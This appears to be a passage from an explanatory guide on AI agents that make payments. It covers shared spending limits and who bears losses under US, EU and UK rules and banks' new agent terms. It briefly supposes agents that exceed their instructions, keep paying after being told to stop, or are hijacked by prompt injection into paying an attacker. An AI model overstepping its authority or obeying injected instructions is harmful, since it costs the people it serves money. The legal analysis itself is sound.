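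A reservation works only if every way of paying draws on the same record. If three apps each enforce their own $5,000 limit, the agents can spend $15,000. Signing a new mandate also shouldn't reset the total while the old one is still valid. Zheng and colleagues note that AP2 supports budgets and a maximum number of purchases, and restricts an agent from creating overlapping mandates. Aviv and colleagues still list mandate reuse as a threat, scoring it 6.3 when a single agent reuses a mandate and 6.7 when several agents do so at the same time.

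Card issuers already reserve money when they approve a purchase, but a spending cap can still fail if the spending total updates late, as Stripe's can. ChainIT has proposed a reservation system, and ActWithin's design also reserves money for competing requests. In the MetaMask test, a rejected payment restored the balance and the counters. But the test ran its approved payments one after another, so it provides little evidence of what happens when many requests arrive at once.

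A business with several agents should try this in its provider's test environment by setting a $5 limit and sending two $4 requests at the same moment; one of them should fail. The studio has one agent and makes only a few payments a month, so its software can simply queue them instead, waiting for each result before sending the next.

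## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

When a wrong payment gets past the limits and approvals, the customer first has to ask the recipient to return it. If the recipient refuses or has disappeared, the customer, the bank or the agent's developer has to bear the loss. The US rules, which are much older than AI agents, treat household accounts, credit cards and business accounts differently, so the same mistake can cost one customer $50 and another the full amount.

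### Household bank accounts

Regulation E, a CFPB rule, protects consumers who pay electronically from a bank account. It implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers ACH transfers, instant payments and debit card purchases, but generally not wires.

The bank has to refund most of an unauthorized transfer. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it "without actual authority" and she got no benefit from it. But it counts as authorized if she furnished the "access device" to the person who made the transfer, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. An access device is a card, code or other means of starting transfers, including a username and password.

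The exception applies even if the person using the account goes beyond what the account holder allowed. If she lends her debit card and PIN to a relative who is supposed to withdraw $100 but takes $800, she bears the whole $800.

It is unclear how these rules apply to an AI agent, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. A court could treat the agent as the consumer's tool, in which case she made the payment herself. Or it could treat the agent's provider as the person who made the payment, using a password she gave it. Either way, she probably bears the loss when the agent makes a mistake.

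If a transfer is unauthorized, the most she can lose depends on how quickly she reports the problem.

| When she tells the bank | Most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her card or password | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | The amounts above, plus any later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |

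Suppose a customer learns on Monday that a thief has her password but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. She loses $50 if the thief took $3,800 on Tuesday, but $500 if he took it on Thursday and the bank can show that a report by Wednesday would have stopped him.

A consumer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Under the regulation's official commentary, they apply even if she wrote her PIN on her card. The bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. It normally has 10 business days to investigate, or 45 days if it credits the money to her account in the meantime.

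### Credit cards

Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, a cardholder loses at most $50 to unauthorized use of a credit card. But use counts as authorized if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable to believe she had given permission. An agent that has her card number with her consent probably has some kind of authority, even if it buys the wrong thing.

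With a credit card, she can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't what the seller agreed to supply, if she writes to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. She doesn't have to pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards, although the card network's chargeback rules may help. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) lists this difference among the main points from a banking conference in November.

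Neither protection helps much if an agent orders 144 notebooks instead of 12 and the shop delivers all 144. The customer then depends on the shop's returns policy.

### Business accounts

Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs the bank transfers and wires the studio sends.

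Under Article 4A, a bank can charge a business for a payment that nobody at the business authorized if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password plus a code, and the bank followed it in good faith. The business can still recover the money if it proves that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got the login details from a source it controlled. That is hard to prove if the business gave its password to an agent.

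The online agreement that Citi (2026) updated in November applies these principles to small businesses as well as consumers. Customers agree that Citi's security procedures are commercially reasonable and are meant to verify authorization, not to catch errors. If the payee's name and account number don't match, the recipient's bank may pay by number alone. Citi's wire terms make the customer responsible for losses from an incorrect account number. Business customers also accept responsibility when employees or outsiders use their credentials without permission.

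The studio is better protected if it pays by credit card, because the $50 limit on unauthorized use applies to business credit cards too. An issuer and a business can agree to waive the limit only if the issuer provides at least ten cards for the business's employees. A studio that creates a new virtual credit card for every purchase may want to ask whether the issuer counts each one toward the ten. The limit doesn't apply to debit or prepaid cards, and the consumer's right to dispute charges for undelivered goods doesn't extend to business credit. In both cases, the studio depends on its card agreement and the card network's rules.

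### What the banks wrote into their terms

| Bank | When the terms apply | Effect on a customer who uses an outside agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | November 24, 2026 | The agent's transactions count as authorized, and the customer must be able to prove that she withdrew its access |
| JPMorgan Chase | January 1, 2027 | Giving an agent access authorizes everything it does |
| Citi | November 2026 | The agent's actions count as authorized, and so do those of anyone who obtains the password from it |
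| PNC | November 18, 2026 | The customer is responsible for the agent's actions, including its mistakes |

A new section of Wells Fargo's online access agreement makes agent use "at your own risk" and disclaims any duty to monitor agents, according to a legal update in the National Law Review. The bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder, stating that requests through an agent "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

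Most of this applied to people before it was extended to software. Under the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer who gave an employee or relative access was already responsible for transactions she "did not want or intend". Her responsibility ended once she had told the bank and it had had a reasonable opportunity to act.

A customer must withdraw an agent's access in time, keep evidence that she did so and show it to the bank on request, according to *Bankerna*, an article from the Swedish business news site Realtid. The demand for proof is new. A Wells Fargo spokesperson told American Banker that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when they do.

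JPMorgan Chase put its terms for agents in an updated Digital Services Agreement. Realtid dates the change to October 27, which was probably when the bank published it. The bank's website *Terms of use* also require an agent to identify itself, label its traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. The customer is responsible if the agent misinterprets her instructions or exceeds its authority.

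Citi's terms go furthest in holding the customer responsible. If the agent leaks the customer's password, Citi treats whatever a stranger does with it as authorized by her. Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate, even if the agent's action contradicts her instructions. The terms don't apply to agents that Citi provides. According to TechRadar, a Citi spokesperson said the update to its terms clarified the risks and reinforced customers' responsibility. TechRadar also reports that PNC and Citizens made similar changes.

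### What a contract can't waive

No agreement can waive a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If a transfer is unauthorized under Regulation E, a bank therefore can't make the consumer pay for it by calling it authorized in a contract.

Citi's clause on leaked passwords conflicts most clearly with the act. A consumer hasn't furnished a password to a thief who steals it from the agent's provider. CFPB guidance from 2021 treated a transfer as unauthorized when a hacker had stolen the login details from a third party. Citi's agreement also makes the bank's own records of online access conclusive "unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary", although the act puts the burden of proof on the bank. However, Citi's clause on agents' errors makes an exception for applicable law, and JPMorgan Chase's website terms preserve the bank's legal responsibilities to clients.

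Wells Fargo's demand for proof raises a similar problem. Realtid reports that Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can show that she ordered an agent to stop but it carries on. Under Regulation E, the answer depends on whether the customer told the bank that the agent was no longer authorized. Once she has, the agent's later transfers no longer fall under the exception for people she gave access to her account. She should therefore notify the bank as well as the agent's provider, and change her password.

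An unenforceable clause can still save the bank money, because a customer who believes it is binding may never file a claim. The National Law Review's update advises banks to put their terms on agents in plain language where customers will see them, ideally when a customer registers a new device. It also advises them to make sure they can act on a customer's notice, for instance by resetting her login details and registered devices.

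Businesses have fewer rights than consumers that a contract can't remove. Under Article 4A, a bank must refund an unauthorized payment if it had no reasonable security procedure or didn't follow the one it had, and a contract can't remove that duty. But the contract usually determines the procedure.

### One $3,800 payment, five ways

Suppose a US household owes a roofer $3,800. Its agent has the bank password, and the money goes to a stranger who won't return it. The household reports this to its bank within two business days. The table shows the household's loss in four versions of this case, followed by the studio's loss when its agent misreads the supplier's account number.

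| What happened | Most the customer loses | How certain the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the payee | $3,800 | Settled |
| A prompt injection hijacked the agent | $50 or $3,800 | Arguable |
| A thief used a password that the agent's provider had leaked | $50 | Settled under Regulation E, but Citi's terms conflict with it |
| The agent misread the payee and paid by credit card | Between nothing and $3,800 | Arguable |
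| The studio's agent misread the payee | $3,800 | Settled |

"Settled" means the rules point clearly to one answer, not that a court has applied them to an AI agent. How much the customer could recover from the agent's developer is unknown in all five cases.

When the agent misreads the payee, the bank has followed an instruction that came with the right password. The bank can try to reverse the ACH transfer but doesn't have to get the money back. The household can also sue the recipient, who normally has no right to keep a mistaken payment. Meanwhile, the household still owes the roofer, so it may have to find $7,600.

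Liability in the prompt injection case depends on who made the transfer. The household can argue that the attacker did, by using the household's password without permission. The 2021 guidance supports this by analogy, because it treated a transfer as unauthorized if a fraudster tricked the consumer into revealing her password and then used it. The bank can reply that the agent, not the attacker, had the password, and that the household is responsible if its agent does more than it was allowed to do.

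The bank could also argue that deceiving a customer's software is no different from deceiving the customer. Wells Fargo's 2025 terms don't count a transfer as unauthorized if someone deceived the customer into making it, according to La Nación's *Wells Fargo hace un movimiento importante para enviar dinero desde EE.UU* (2025). But this household never decided to pay the attacker, whereas a deceived customer does decide to send the money. The household's argument seems slightly stronger, though a court could side with either.

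In the leaked-password case, the household's two days start when it learns of the theft, even if the provider discovered it weeks earlier. The 60 days start with the bank's statement, so someone in the household should still read the statements.

Suppose the agent used the credit card to pay a roofing company with a similar name. If that company did no work and won't refund the money, the household can dispute the charge on the grounds that it never received the service. The issuer might respond that the company never agreed to provide one. If an attacker had hijacked the agent instead, the household could argue that the charge was unauthorized and that its loss was therefore limited to $50.

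For the studio, it is settled who bears the loss only when the agent itself makes a mistake. After a prompt injection, the studio would have to show that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, which is difficult when its own agent sent the order. After a leak, the studio could argue that it didn't control the source, the agent company's servers. If that argument failed, it would lose the whole $3,800, whereas a household would lose $50.

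### The EU and the UK

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive of 2015 still governs these losses. For online payments, banks must normally require strong customer authentication, a form of multi-factor authentication. Each approval must apply to one amount and one payee, so an agent can't use the approval of a €38 payment to send €3,800.

If a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used her password doesn't by itself prove that she authorized the payment. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if she was grossly negligent with her login details. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, she loses nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

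The exception for gross negligence could leave a European household worse off than an American one after a leak. A bank could argue that a customer was grossly negligent to type a password into an agent's app against the bank's terms. Under Regulation E, negligence doesn't affect the limits on a customer's liability. The risk is smaller if the agent works through a licensed payment initiation company, because the bank refunds the customer first and the company has to compensate the bank if the company was at fault.

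In Europe too, the customer usually bears the loss when an agent misreads an account number, although her bank must help her try to recover the money. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer and warn about a mismatch. The customer bears the loss if the agent ignores this warning, but the bank may have to refund her if it skipped the check.

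EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. It would make payment companies refund customers when a fraudster impersonates the company. The agreement includes a long transition period, so the 2015 directive still applies to payments made in late 2026.

The UK kept most of the EU rules, but the customer bears up to £35 of a loss instead of €50. A four-person studio would normally count as a micro-enterprise and have the same protection as a household. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to refund most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. It is unknown whether this scheme covers a payment made when an attacker tricks the customer's agent and never contacts the customer.

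In January 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of how AI, including agents that act for consumers, could change retail financial services. The review doesn't itself change who bears the loss. According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026), remarks by financial officials in different parts of the world on November 16 suggest that regulators share a concern about how a bank can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

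### Who should pay

Banks argue that the customer should bear the loss because she chose the agent, ignored their warnings and is the only one who knows what she asked it to do. But she can't inspect the model or judge how well it resists attacks. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, says consumers "approve goals, not every click", in remarks Realtid translated from Wired.

Banks could more easily argue that password sharing is unreasonable if they offered customers a safer, bank-approved way to connect an agent, with its own limits, according to the National Law Review's update. Most large banks offer no such connection for payments.

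The argument for making banks pay is that they can compare payments across millions of accounts, delay suspicious ones and spread the losses. Consumer groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have argued similarly for refunding scam victims. A 2024 bill in Congress would have required such refunds, but it didn't pass. If banks had to cover mistakes by agents they hadn't chosen and whose instructions they couldn't see, they would probably block more agents.

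A New York enforcement attorney argued at the November conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. The developer is the only party that can make the model more resistant to prompt injection, and liability would give it a financial reason to do so. But if an instruction is vague, it may be hard to tell whether the agent exceeded its authority. A small developer also might not survive an attack that hit all its customers at once.

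Customers may already be able to hold some developers liable under Regulation E. A company takes on most of a bank's duties under the rule if it provides electronic payments from an account it doesn't hold, issues the customer an access device for them, and has no agreement with the bank that holds the account. A customer could make the untested argument that her login to the agent is such a device, and that a payment to the wrong person is an error the developer must correct.

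When an agent is hijacked or a password leaks, the fairest arrangement seems to be for the bank to refund the customer first, then recover the money from the developer if the developer was at fault. The customer gets her money back quickly, and the company that can fix the weakness pays for the loss. The EU treats licensed payment initiation companies this way, but the arrangement depends on the developer having a licence and enough money or insurance to pay. The bank has less reason to be involved when an agent makes an ordinary mistake.

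Congress and the Treasury haven't settled who should bear the loss. When Senator Gallego asked Jurata, the Treasury nominee, who should be responsible for an unauthorized transfer by a rogue agent, she called the question "incredibly timely" but wouldn't take a position, according to FedScoop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI developers in general should be "liable for what they build and generate", and opposed exempting them from liability, but he wasn't proposing a specific rule for payments.

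On September 2, members of the House Financial Services Committee questioned Circle, a stablecoin issuer, about the identity controls needed when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). The National Law Review reports that regulators have privately indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarifying. Courts may have to settle these questions first, since lawyers for financial companies expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

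### Developers' own guarantees

Meta gives Muse users free cover for purchases, up to $1,000 per claim. It includes damage, loss and price drops, Cybernews reports.

The listed risks are mainly problems with goods after purchase. A wrong payee, a hijacked agent and a leaked bank password are different problems, which the guarantee may not cover. Even if it applied to the misdirected $3,800, the customer would still lose $2,800.

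Before relying on a developer's guarantee, a customer should check whether it covers the agent's own mistakes, bank transfers as well as card purchases, and business users. She should also check the deadline for claims, any yearly maximum, and whether she must first seek a refund from the merchant or bank. A guarantee that covers only purchases that arrive damaged would not cover the studio's loss if its agent paid the $3,800 invoice to the wrong account.
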